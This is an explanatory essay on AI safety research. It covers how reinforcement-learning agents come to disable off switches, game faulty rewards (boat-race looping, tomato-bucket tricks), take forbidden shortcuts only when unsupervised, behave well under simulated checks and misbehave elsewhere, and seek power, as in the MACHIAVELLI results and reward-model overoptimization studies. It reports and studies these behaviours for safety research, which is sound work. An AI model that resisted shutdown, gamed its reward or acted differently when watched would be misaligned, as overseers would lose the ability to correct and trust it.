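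In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), the short route takes 8 steps and the long one 12. The short route therefore earns 42 if nobody stops the agent and −100 if someone does, an average of −29. The long route always earns 38, so an agent that maximizes its average reward will take it and press the button. It would do so even if interruptions were rare. If the chance of an interruption is *p*, the short route averages 42 − 142*p*, which falls below 38 once *p* exceeds 2.8%.

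Leike and colleagues want the agent to take the short route even though the supervisor may stop it, because the supervisor has a good reason to do so, such as preventing a collision with a worker. They therefore judge agents only on episodes without an interruption, where the short route scores 42 and the longer one scores 38.

A2C, an actor-critic method trained by policy gradient, learned to press the button on this grid, while Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network, walked straight down the corridor.

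### What Rainbow learned from an interruption

The supervisor stops the agent by overwriting its action. The agent chooses "left", but the program executes "up". Suppose moving left from this square is worth *V*. The interrupted step gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent on the same square, so Q-learning moves its estimate for "up" toward −1 + γ*V*. The estimate for "left" doesn't change, because the agent didn't move left.

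Rainbow therefore learns from an interruption only that going up wastes a step. It values the square at *V*, the value of its best action there, as if it would never be interrupted. It then values the route that presses the button at 38 and the other route at 42, so it ignores the button.

This works only if Rainbow learns from the action the program actually executed, which required Leike and colleagues to make a small change to their code. If the code had recorded "left" instead, Rainbow would have learned that moving left often fails and loses many points, and pressing the button would have looked worthwhile.

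By contrast, A2C's critic learns the average return that actually follows each situation in this grid, including the long runs of lost points after an interruption, so it learns a low value for the corridor.

Rainbow's indifference also means it has no tendency to avoid disabling the interruption. If the button had been on the shortest route, Rainbow would have walked over it and disabled the interruption.

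### Why the equation has no place for a supervisor

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) had predicted Rainbow's result. They call a learner safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so. Their example is a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of its task, it has more reason to stay inside, although its designers care more about the boxes outside.

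"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible when it keeps its estimates in a table and continues to try every action in every situation. The supervisor therefore can't start out interrupting the agent every time it reaches a particular situation, but the chance of an interruption can rise slowly toward 100%.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this to any rule that replaces an agent's actions. Their argument needs only the Bellman optimality equation, which the finished estimates of a Q-learner satisfy:

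$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Let P_A(*a*|π, *s*) be the probability that the program executes action *a* in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. Without a supervisor, this equals π(*a*|*s*). The reward R and the next state *s′* depend on the executed action, regardless of who chose it. The maximum in the equation covers every action in the next state, including any that the supervisor would block. P_A therefore does not appear in the equation, so the equation has the same solution as it would without a supervisor. Interruptions change how often the agent sees each state-action pair, but not what it should learn from each one.

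An agent that directly maximizes reward solves a different problem:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad a_t \sim P_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s_t)$$

Here the overwritten actions affect the total, so the agent gains by avoiding any that cost it reward.

### Two versions of Sarsa

Sarsa is another value-based method. It resembles Q-learning, but it replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action *a′*:

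$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Without a supervisor, *a′* is the agent's next action. When there is a supervisor, *a′* can be defined in two ways. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that the program executes next, while "virtual" Sarsa uses an action newly sampled from the agent's own policy.

An agent stuck in the corridor is forced "up" again at the next step, and empirical Sarsa uses that executed action in its update. With a discount of 0.99, if the interruption never ended, its estimate would have to satisfy Q = −1 + 0.99Q, which gives −100. This also lowers the estimated values of the steps leading into the corridor. Virtual Sarsa would draw "left" instead and, like Q-learning, estimate values as if the agent could walk on.

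Langlois and Everitt tested both versions alongside Q-learning and an evolution strategy. An evolution strategy tries variations of a policy and keeps those that raise the reward over whole episodes. The last column is for a second grid, where the agent can drink a flask of whisky that disrupts its later actions.

| Method | What it assumes about the next action | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
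|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best available action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | A draw from its own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action really executed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Nothing; it compares total rewards | Yes | No |

Empirical Sarsa is a value-based agent like Q-learning, since it learns action-values and prefers the action with the highest value, yet it disables the switch. Knowing that an agent is value-based therefore isn't enough to predict whether it will disable the switch. That depends on whether the actions actually taken affect the values it learns.

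Leike and colleagues had said the difference depends on whether a method learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or about the best policy (off-policy). Virtual Sarsa is an exception, because it is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning. Its result was less stable than the others, though, with individual training runs switching between the two routes. Langlois and Everitt attribute the switching to a fixed learning rate.

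Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy also differ in how far they go to avoid supervision. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future interruptions but values its current action as if it will be carried out. It will therefore move toward places with less supervision, but it won't change its current behavior to avoid triggering an intervention. An evolution strategy can do both. In a test where the supervisor first checked the policy in a simulation, it learned to behave well in the simulation and misbehave elsewhere.

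Policy-gradient agents don't fit neatly into either group. In another test, an agent chose among three levers with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but a program tended to pull whichever levers the agent favored least. Q-learning always chose the best lever and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to choose mostly the worst lever and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE chose the two better levers about equally often and averaged −0.54, the lowest score. Its update raises the probability of executed actions as if the policy had chosen them, so it no longer follows the gradient of the reward it gets. A2C's behavior in the warehouse therefore doesn't show that every policy-gradient agent will work around every kind of interruption.

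### The same blindness at the whisky flask

In the whisky grid of Leike and colleagues, the flask stands on the direct path to a gold coin worth 50 points. Drinking earns 5 points, but afterwards the agent acts at random 90% of the time and struggles to reach the coin. Each step again takes away 1 point. Walking around the flask takes 6 steps and earns 44 points. The direct path is two steps shorter and includes the 5 points for drinking, so it would earn 51 if drinking didn't make the agent act at random.

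Rainbow drank the whisky. Its update assumes that it will take the best action at every later step, so it estimates a return of 51 for drinking and 44 for avoiding the whisky, however often drinking has made it move at random. When Leike and colleagues gave the same program a Sarsa update, it learned to avoid the whisky.

The Rainbow agent in this test also ran without a standard feature that adds up the rewards from several real steps before taking the maximum over estimated values. With three steps, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because those steps included its own random moves. The same feature could also make its estimates reflect the reward lost to interruptions, so an off-the-shelf Rainbow agent may be more likely to disable the off switch than the one tested.

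None of the four methods in the table behaves as its designers would like in both grids. Langlois and Everitt note that engineers can sometimes get around this by choosing which actions the agent records. If a Q-learner records the action it intended after drinking, it treats the disruption as part of its environment and learns to avoid the flask. It can still record executed actions when a supervisor intervenes. But the engineers have to know in advance which disruptions the agent should ignore and which it should prevent.

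### What an imitator would do

A behavior-cloned policy would copy its demonstrators here too, regardless of how much reward an interruption loses. If 30% of them pressed the button that disables the off switch, a clone that samples its actions would press it about 30% of the time. A clone of the trained A2C agent would press the button, and a clone of Rainbow would not.

To ignore interruptions, a clone needs recordings of the actions its demonstrators intended, whereas Q-learning needs the actions that were executed. If the clone's recordings show executed actions and don't mark interruptions, each interrupted demonstrator adds more than 90 examples of "up" in the corridor, while each uninterrupted one adds a single "left". With equal numbers of interrupted and uninterrupted demonstrators, the clone would choose "up" about 99% of the time and get stuck even with no supervisor present.

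A clone that has learned to plan from its demonstrators is harder to predict. If the demonstrators worked around obstacles to the goal, the clone might also work around an off switch that none of them had ever seen.

### When the interruption is part of the world

The protection disappears if the agent learns about shutdown as an event in its environment. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) tested an ordinary Q-learner in a grid where the episode ends unless the agent disables its off switch within two steps. Reaching the goal earns 1 point but takes more than two steps. The Q-learner disabled the switch. Shutdown is a change of state in this grid, so the Bellman equation includes it, and leaving the switch alone is worth 0.

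Interrupting one agent can also change what another learns. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car can therefore learn to follow too closely, because this stops Adam from braking. Nobody overrides the actions of Bob's car, so the usual protection doesn't apply to it. The paper proves that learners that see only their own actions can lose safe interruptibility this way, even with an update rule like Q-learning's. Such learners can regain it if they can detect interruptions and remove the affected experience from their training data.

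Planning doesn't automatically remove the protection. Orseau and Armstrong proved that even an idealized planner, able to learn any computable deterministic environment, can be made safely interruptible. However, they treat the interruption as part of the agent, not the environment, so the planner has no reason to include it in its predictions. If a robot learned from its cameras that robots stop moving after people press a red button, its model of the world would include the interruption, and it could work out what it would gain by disabling the button.

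Language models can learn about an off switch by reading a description of it. Gallego described the warehouse grid to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash and told them only to navigate efficiently. In the episodes without an interruption, Claude took the 12-step route over the button, while Gemini's results were mixed. Claude switched to the short route after receiving warnings that a step had been dangerous. Both models also took the whisky, which the description listed as worth 5 points without mentioning its effect. After one round of reviewing their rewards, they avoided it. A Q-learner that records executed actions would not learn to do this. These models combine imitation with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this test which of the two led Claude to the button.

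Researchers have tried changing what an agent gains from staying on when it knows about its off switch. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes moving an interrupted agent into a simulation where it can keep earning reward, so that it loses nothing. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) considers an agent that knows its estimate of what people want may be wrong, and examines when its best policy is to let a person switch it off.

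Turner and colleagues instead penalize an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of randomly chosen other goals, compared with doing nothing. Disabling an off switch changes the agent's ability to achieve almost all of these goals, because an agent that is off can't achieve anything. A version that planned nine steps ahead left the switch alone, but a model-free version disabled it.

The model-free version failed because it looked only one step ahead. Suppose one of the other goals gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With a discount of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, which is worth 249. The one-step comparison therefore gives a difference of 1, while a planner that follows inaction through to the shutdown gets a difference of about 250. To leave the switch alone in this case,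 the agent needed to predict the consequences of its actions.

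## Whether reward-trained agents seek more power

Disabling an off switch is an example of an instrumental tendency, which means seeking things that are useful for many goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have predicted that many kinds of intelligent agents will have such tendencies, an idea called instrumental convergence. Researchers have tried to make this idea precise with several theorems, and they can use a collection of text games to measure how much power different agents gather.

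### Counting the ways a game can end

Suppose Pac-Man is at a fork where a ghost kills him if he goes left. If he goes right, he can finish the game with either an apple or a cherry. A goal gives one of these three endings a value of 10, another 5 and the last 0, so there are six possible goals. Under four of them, the best ending is a fruit, so Pac-Man has to stay alive to reach it. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use this example to introduce a result that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, had proved for a much larger class of environments.

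Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by taking any reward function, shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many of the shuffled versions favor each option. If one option leads to a copy of everything the other leads to, and the two parts of the environment are suitably separate, at least as many shuffled versions favor the first option as the second. Simulations usually represent shutdown as a state that the agent can't leave. An agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future therefore has one place to settle if it shuts down and usually many if it stays on, so most reward functions favor staying on.

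Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the best return an agent could get from it, averaged over many possible reward functions *R*. They leave out the reward for already being there and rescale the rest:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state with only one ending has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent go straight to the better of two endings has a power of 2/3, and one that lets it go straight to the best of three has 3/4. But gaining power isn't always optimal. In one small environment, Turner and colleagues found a move that leads to a power of 3/4 instead of 2/3 but is optimal for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

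The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, with shutdown as part of the environment. It applies equally to a Q-learner and a policy-gradient agent that have both reached such a policy, because it depends on the final policy, not how training found it. An imitation-trained policy meets the optimality condition only if its demonstrators were optimal.

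### Agents that fall short of optimal

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimality. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing one of its settings, such as the reward function, can switch its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. For each of the two Pac-Man goals that favor death, swapping the value of death with that of the apple gives one new goal that favors survival, and swapping it with that of the cherry gives another. In general, if every setting that favors the smaller set yields *n* settings that favor the larger one, with no duplicates, then settings that favor the larger set are at least *n* times as common.

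Many decision procedures pass this test. They include sampling endings in proportion to the exponential of their value, accepting any ending whose value is above a threshold, drawing a few endings at random and taking the best, and even seeking the lowest value.

That breadth makes the theorem a poor way to rank training methods. Averaged over Pac-Man's six goals, an argmax agent survives two thirds of the time. Every other procedure just listed has the same average, as does an agent that ignores values and picks an ending at random, because shuffling the values makes every ending equally likely. An argmax agent is more predictable once we know its goal, since it always survives under four of the goals and never under the other two.

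Picking an ending at random also takes skill. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to driving to a random destination, which is very different from randomly turning the steering wheel. Only a competent agent can choose an ending that takes a hundred correct moves to reach.

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. Far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most goals that depend on the final screen would require the agent to leave. But a standard deep Q-network explores too poorly to leave the room, so changing the rewards for the items it collects can't make it go elsewhere. Go-Explore, an algorithm that explores much better, is probably retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that reinforcement learning will become more retargetable as it improves, and that trained agents will eventually tend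 to seek power in the real world. If so, exploration and skill matter more than whether an agent learns values. The policy-gradient agent that almost never lied would also be hard to retarget toward lying, because it would seldom discover how much reward lying brings.

Because a clone ignores reward, it resembles a "stubborn" procedure that makes the same choice whatever the setting, which Turner and Tadepalli use as a counterexample. But changing the demonstrators does retarget a clone, and changing the prompt retargets a language model that follows instructions. The theorem's count would then have to cover the demonstrations and instructions that people actually supply, which are nothing like random shuffles. For example, people playing Pac-Man rarely head for the ghost on purpose. For an imitator, the theorem therefore adds little to directly examining how much power its demonstrators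 sought.

### Goals that training leaves open

When an agent learns from reward, its training also rules out many reward functions. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only the goals under which the agent's behavior in training was already optimal. In CoinRun, these include reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. They then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on but can't return to any state it saw in training. Shuffling the rewards of the new states doesn't change how well a goal fits the training.

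Suppose one of these goals makes shutdown the best choice. In this setting, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can receive the reward for some other states repeatedly by revisiting them. With a discount of 0.9, a state that the agent reaches on its third step and never leaves is worth 8.1 times its reward. If shutdown is still better, its reward must be larger than that state's, so swapping the two rewards makes staying on better. With *n* states of this kind, each goal that makes shutdown better yields *n* different goals that make staying on better. Ignoring ties, staying on is therefore better under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals, which is 75% with three such states and 99% with 99.

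Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this figure and hope that others will relax them. One assumption is that rewards are never negative, but an agent that loses a point at every step, like the one in the warehouse, can have good reason to end the episode early.

The least realistic assumption is that training picks a goal at random from those that fit the agent's training. Brown and Young's maze agents, for example, valued unfamiliar objects according to their colors and shapes. A network that generalizes like this won't value a shutdown state and a room full of coins interchangeably. It might avoid shutdown or seek it, depending on which rewarded things the shutdown state resembles.

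The proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally for its goal in a place it has never been. A planner with a good model of that place could do this. Unless training has created a planner inside the network, a Q-network has only the values it happens to produce for unfamiliar states, and a policy-gradient agent or a clone has only its action probabilities. The theorem therefore gives more reason to worry about agents that plan than about value-based agents as such.

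### Whether agents would pursue what is useful to them

A theorem about what is useful to agents doesn't establish what they will do, even if it is correct. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, for which he finds no good argument.

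He points out that Turner and colleagues prove a result about keeping options open and only conjecture that agents will take resources from others. They measure power by how well placed an agent is to achieve a range of goals. An agent could want power in this sense to pursue a goal such as saving whales.

Thorstad also thinks the counting method proves too much. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions favor going there. The Pac-Man example has the same weakness. If we distinguish ten ways of being killed by the ghost and give all twelve endings different values, death is the best choice under ten twelfths of the goals. A sensible agent would regard the ten deaths as much the same, but then we can no longer predict what it will do by counting states.

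Thorstad's last objection is to the shuffling itself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with these values swapped would be a robber, and if blackmail and murder are added to the list, most shuffles produce a criminal's values. This doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to have become a criminal, because his values came from his upbringing and not from a shuffle. He expects an intelligent agent with reasonably good training to learn values in a similar way.

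This is a strong objection to treating the count as a probability, but it doesn't show that a bad goal is unlikely. The CoinRun agent learned to run past the coin even though its reward was correct. Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems and that language models understand much more about what people want. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. That answer shows understanding, but a model's answers are weak evidence of how it will act.

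Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited claim about agents that maximize expected utility and whose goals we know nothing about. He defines an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one option offers everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it. With a little idealization, this applies to staying alive and acquiring free information.

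Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them without more information about the agent's goals. With four possible outcomes, for example, one option might let the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. Which kind of power is more useful depends on the agent's goals. An agent that would be happy with anything but one disaster gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second.

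Tarsney thinks the argument predicts behavior better when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. Suppose there are 100 outcomes with random utilities between 0 and 1. The best has an average utility of about 0.99. If the alternative to seeking power is a single random outcome, with an average utility of 0.5, an agent facing these averages would accept up to a 49% risk of ending up with nothing. If it could already choose freely among ten of the outcomes, its average utility would be 0.91, and it would accept only about an 8% risk. Agents in a world with many competing powers, where grabbing for more is dangerous, may therefore have little reason to seek more power.

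An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimated value, and whose estimates are accurate, fits Tarsney's assumption of expected-utility maximization better than an imitation-trained policy that samples its actions. But Tarsney doesn't claim that real agents will have random goals, or that gaining power always means taking it from others.

### Power and harm in text games

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark measures how agents actually behave rather than what behavior would be useful to them. It consists of 134 text adventures with more than 572,000 scenes, many of which offer a choice of actions. Annotations record how each choice affects four kinds of power: physical energy, money, influence on other characters' well-being, and social standing. An agent's power score is the total over all the scenes it plays. Separate scores count ethical violations, such as stealing or deception,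 and scenes in which the agent makes other characters worse off.

Pan and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in 2023, tested a Q-learner and an agent that used GPT-4 to choose its actions. They found that training for reward produced power-seeking and other harmful behavior. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) cite the benchmark as evidence that models like GPT-4 also tend to lie and behave unethically to get through the games.

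Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, ran a newer comparison on ten of the games. They trained a separate Q-learner on each game for 50,000 steps. The language-model agent used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a small model from 2023, and had no training on the games. It read the scene, a list of achievements to aim for and the available actions, and picked one. In the results below, points are a percentage of those available, and random play sets the other scores to 100:

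| Agent | Points | Power | Violations | Harm to others' well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Q-learner | 29.7 | 163.7 | 162.1 | 176.6 |
| Llama 2 | 12.8 | 101.0 | 103.6 | 97.9 |
| Q-learner with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106.3 | 105.7 | 106.3 |

The Q-learner gathered far more power than Llama 2, but it also played far better. It beat random play by 17.7 points, compared with only 0.9 for Llama 2. If power rose in proportion to points, an agent as weak as Llama 2 would have a power score of about 103, close to the 101 it got. Its low score could reflect poor play rather than a lower tendency to seek power. The scores are also totals, so an agent that survives through more scenes has more opportunities to gain power and do harm.

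Comparing the ordinary Q-learner with the penalized one comes much closer to holding skill equal. A classifier flags actions as immoral, harmful to others or power-seeking, and during training a penalty is subtracted from the estimated value of each flagged action. The penalized agent kept 89% of the ordinary Q-learner's lead over random play in points but only 10% of its lead in power, so most of the extra power was unnecessary for scoring well. Both agents learned action values, so the difference came from what their training discouraged.

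Mujtaba and colleagues also tried steering the ordinary Q-learner after training by mixing its choices equally with those of a classifier that favored less harmful actions. Average power fell to 96.4, but points fell to 15.6, so the penalty during training preserved much more of the agent's skill.

The study doesn't include a skilled imitator. An imitator trained on recordings of the ordinary Q-learner would probably reproduce much of its power-seeking along with its skill, while one trained on the penalized Q-learner would have far less power-seeking to copy.

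## How each kind of agent responds to errors in the reward

Suppose a fault at the junction raises the reward for turning left from 3 to 12, although the designers still value it at 3. A trained Q-learner with a learning rate of one half raises its estimate for "left" from 3 to 7.5 on its next left turn and to 9.75 on the one after. This exceeds its estimate of 9 for "right", so it now prefers left. For a policy-gradient agent that goes left 1% of the time, the average gradient toward left is 3 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.03, so its behavior barely changes at first. The clone keeps turning right 60% of the time.

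The Q-learner's true return falls from 9 to 3. The clone had the lowest return of the three before the fault, but its return is now 6.6, more than twice the Q-learner's.

### What exploration and long training change

The Q-learner has to go left to detect the fault. If it acts at random one time in ten, it goes left 5% of the time, so two left trips take about 40 episodes on average. Without exploration, it never detects the fault and keeps going right.

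The policy-gradient agent never entirely stops trying the left turn. With a learning rate of 0.1, and if every update equaled its average, it would go left half the time after about 360 episodes and 99% of the time after about 720. An agent that initially went left once in a million episodes would need more than 3 million episodes to go left half the time. Long enough training therefore leads both reward-trained agents to the same mistake, while the error in the reward doesn't affect the clone.

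The size of the error matters too. If the reward for turning left were 8, a trained Q-learner that takes the argmax would still always go right, and the policy-gradient agent's average update would still favor right. An agent that samples by the soft formula at a temperature of 10 would go right 52% of the time instead of 65%. If the reward for turning left were 12, the sampling agent would still go right 43% of the time, while the argmax agent would never go right.

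### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Even when the reward is correct, an agent can also estimate it wrongly. Suppose ten actions are each worth exactly 5, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 6.54, because picking the highest tends to pick a large positive error. With a hundred actions, the highest estimate averages 7.51.

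For a large number of options *n*, the average excess is roughly √(2 log *n*) standard deviations. This grows slowly with *n*, but *n* can be enormous. For the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible plans of 100 tokens, the excess would be about 46 standard deviations if the errors were independent. Similar plans usually have similar errors, so the real figure should be lower. This excess is the statistical side of Turner's warning about agents that search for whatever plan an evaluator rates highest.

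Choosing the action with the highest estimate still helps, even though that estimate tends to be too high. If the true values of the ten actions also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen action appears to be 2.18 better than average. Half of that lead is real and half is estimation error, so the agent gains 1.09.

Q-learning can make the problem worse, because its update takes the maximum over the next state's estimates and passes any excess back to earlier states. If every state offers ten equally good actions, the network's errors keep a standard deviation of 1, and the discount is 0.9, then each update keeps 90% of the old excess and adds 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39. The total settles at about 13.9, nine times the excess of 1.54 from a single choice.

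Double Q-learning reduces this overestimation by keeping two sets of estimates, one to pick the action and the other to score it. If their errors are independent, the score of the chosen action is right on average, so in the example with ten actions worth 5, it would average 5 instead of 6.54. A policy-gradient agent that uses its critic only as a baseline avoids this problem because the baseline is the same for every action, so errors in it add noise to the updates but don't favor any action.

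Experience can also correct an overestimate, because an agent that tries the action observes its actual reward. An offline learner can't do this, so it needs a conservative method. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes one that picks the option with the highest lower confidence bound.

 

That bound is the estimate minus an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose one action has averaged a reward of 0.7 over 100 trials and another has earned a reward of 1 in its only trial. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the allowance is two standard errors, the bounds are 0.6 and 0, so the agent picks the first action. It would pick the second if it compared raw averages.

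In a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an offline Q-learner with no such correction earned only 17% to 27% of the best possible return, which the survey attributes to overestimation. Two value-based methods that were more conservative earned about 92%. A clone trained on recordings that stayed close to a good policy earned 96.8%.

### Faulty rewards in two grid worlds

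These corrections don't help when the reward itself is wrong, because more accurate estimates of a faulty reward only make the agent better at collecting it. Leike and colleagues tested this with A2C, the policy-gradient agent from the warehouse, and Rainbow, the Q-learner, which used a version of double Q-learning.

In the boat race, the agent should sail clockwise around a track, and gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It can earn just as much by moving back and forth over one arrow. In another grid, the agent should water tomatoes, and its reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered to it. If it steps into a bucket, all of them look watered.

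In the boat grid, both agents learned to go back and forth instead of completing laps. The reward didn't distinguish between the two behaviors, and neither learning method corrected for that. Both agents also used the bucket in the second grid. In the third, they took a forbidden shortcut, but only when the supervisor who would have punished them was absent.

### Two ways to optimize the same reward model

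Language models provide a closer comparison, because researchers can optimize the same faulty reward in different ways. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Policy-gradient training can then adjust the language model to earn higher scores. Best-of-*n* sampling instead leaves the language model unchanged. The model, an imitator, proposes *n* answers, and an argmax over their scores selects the one to return.

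Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far either method moves the policy from the original model. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the original model, averaged over the new policy's answers. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

For best-of-*n*, we can calculate the divergence by giving each answer a rank *u*, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Choosing the best of *n* makes an answer of rank *u* more likely by a factor of *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers is

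$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 1.4 nats for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples we draw. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice.

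*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this measure, and later work followed its approach. Because human labels were too expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimized the proxy's score by PPO or best-of-*n* and measured how the gold score changed.

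With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. This is overoptimization. With *d* for the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. According to these formulas, best-of-*n* loses all its gains at four times the divergence where its gold score peaks, and reinforcement learning loses them at about 7.4 times the divergence where its own gold score peaks.

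This doesn't mean that reinforcement learning is safer, because PPO used far more divergence to achieve the same improvement. The results were much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, although PPO had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first and reached a higher gold peak. Argmax over samples and policy-gradient training therefore failed in much the same way, and the outcome depended mostly on how hard each one optimized the proxy score.

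The gold score can fall only if the answers that the proxy overrates most also tend to be worse. Random error alone can't explain the fall. In the earlier example with ten actions, half of the apparent lead was real, and a bigger apparent lead would have brought a bigger real gain.

### What newer studies add

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a policy diverges by at most *K* nats and the reward model learned from *M* comparisons, the true gain is at most

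$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data raises it very slowly. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, so the limit rises by only about 40%.

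They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew with the square root of log *M*, which explained 99.2% of the variation for their smallest proxy. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results mainly rule out much faster growth. They found the same pattern with best-of-*n* using up to 8,192 samples and with a calculation that approximates ideal reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty.

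Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences. Combining several reward models helps, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that some failures remain because every model in the ensemble shares them.

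The rise and fall is common but not universal. If a proxy overrates every answer by the same amount, optimizing it does no harm, because the ranking is still correct. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that divergence alone can't rank methods by vulnerability. A large change may lead to answers that the evaluator judges accurately, while a small one may be enough to exploit an error close to the starting point. In one of Wahi's examples, a revised prompt raised a system's pass rate for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system was no more precise at identifying defects, and its weights had not changed.

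*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still lists the conditions under which optimizing a proxy remains safe among the field's most important open problems.

### When it helps to stay close to an imitator

A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward for diverging from the imitator. If the imitator gives answer *y* a probability π₀(*y*) and the penalty has weight λ, the best policy is

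$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

This is the soft policy from earlier, with the imitator as its starting point instead of equal probabilities.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible answers. The imitator gives a good answer 49% of the time, a fair one 49% and a flawed one 2%. Their true chances of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose a faulty reward scores them 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The policies then work out as follows:

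| Policy | Good answer | Fair answer | Flawed answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
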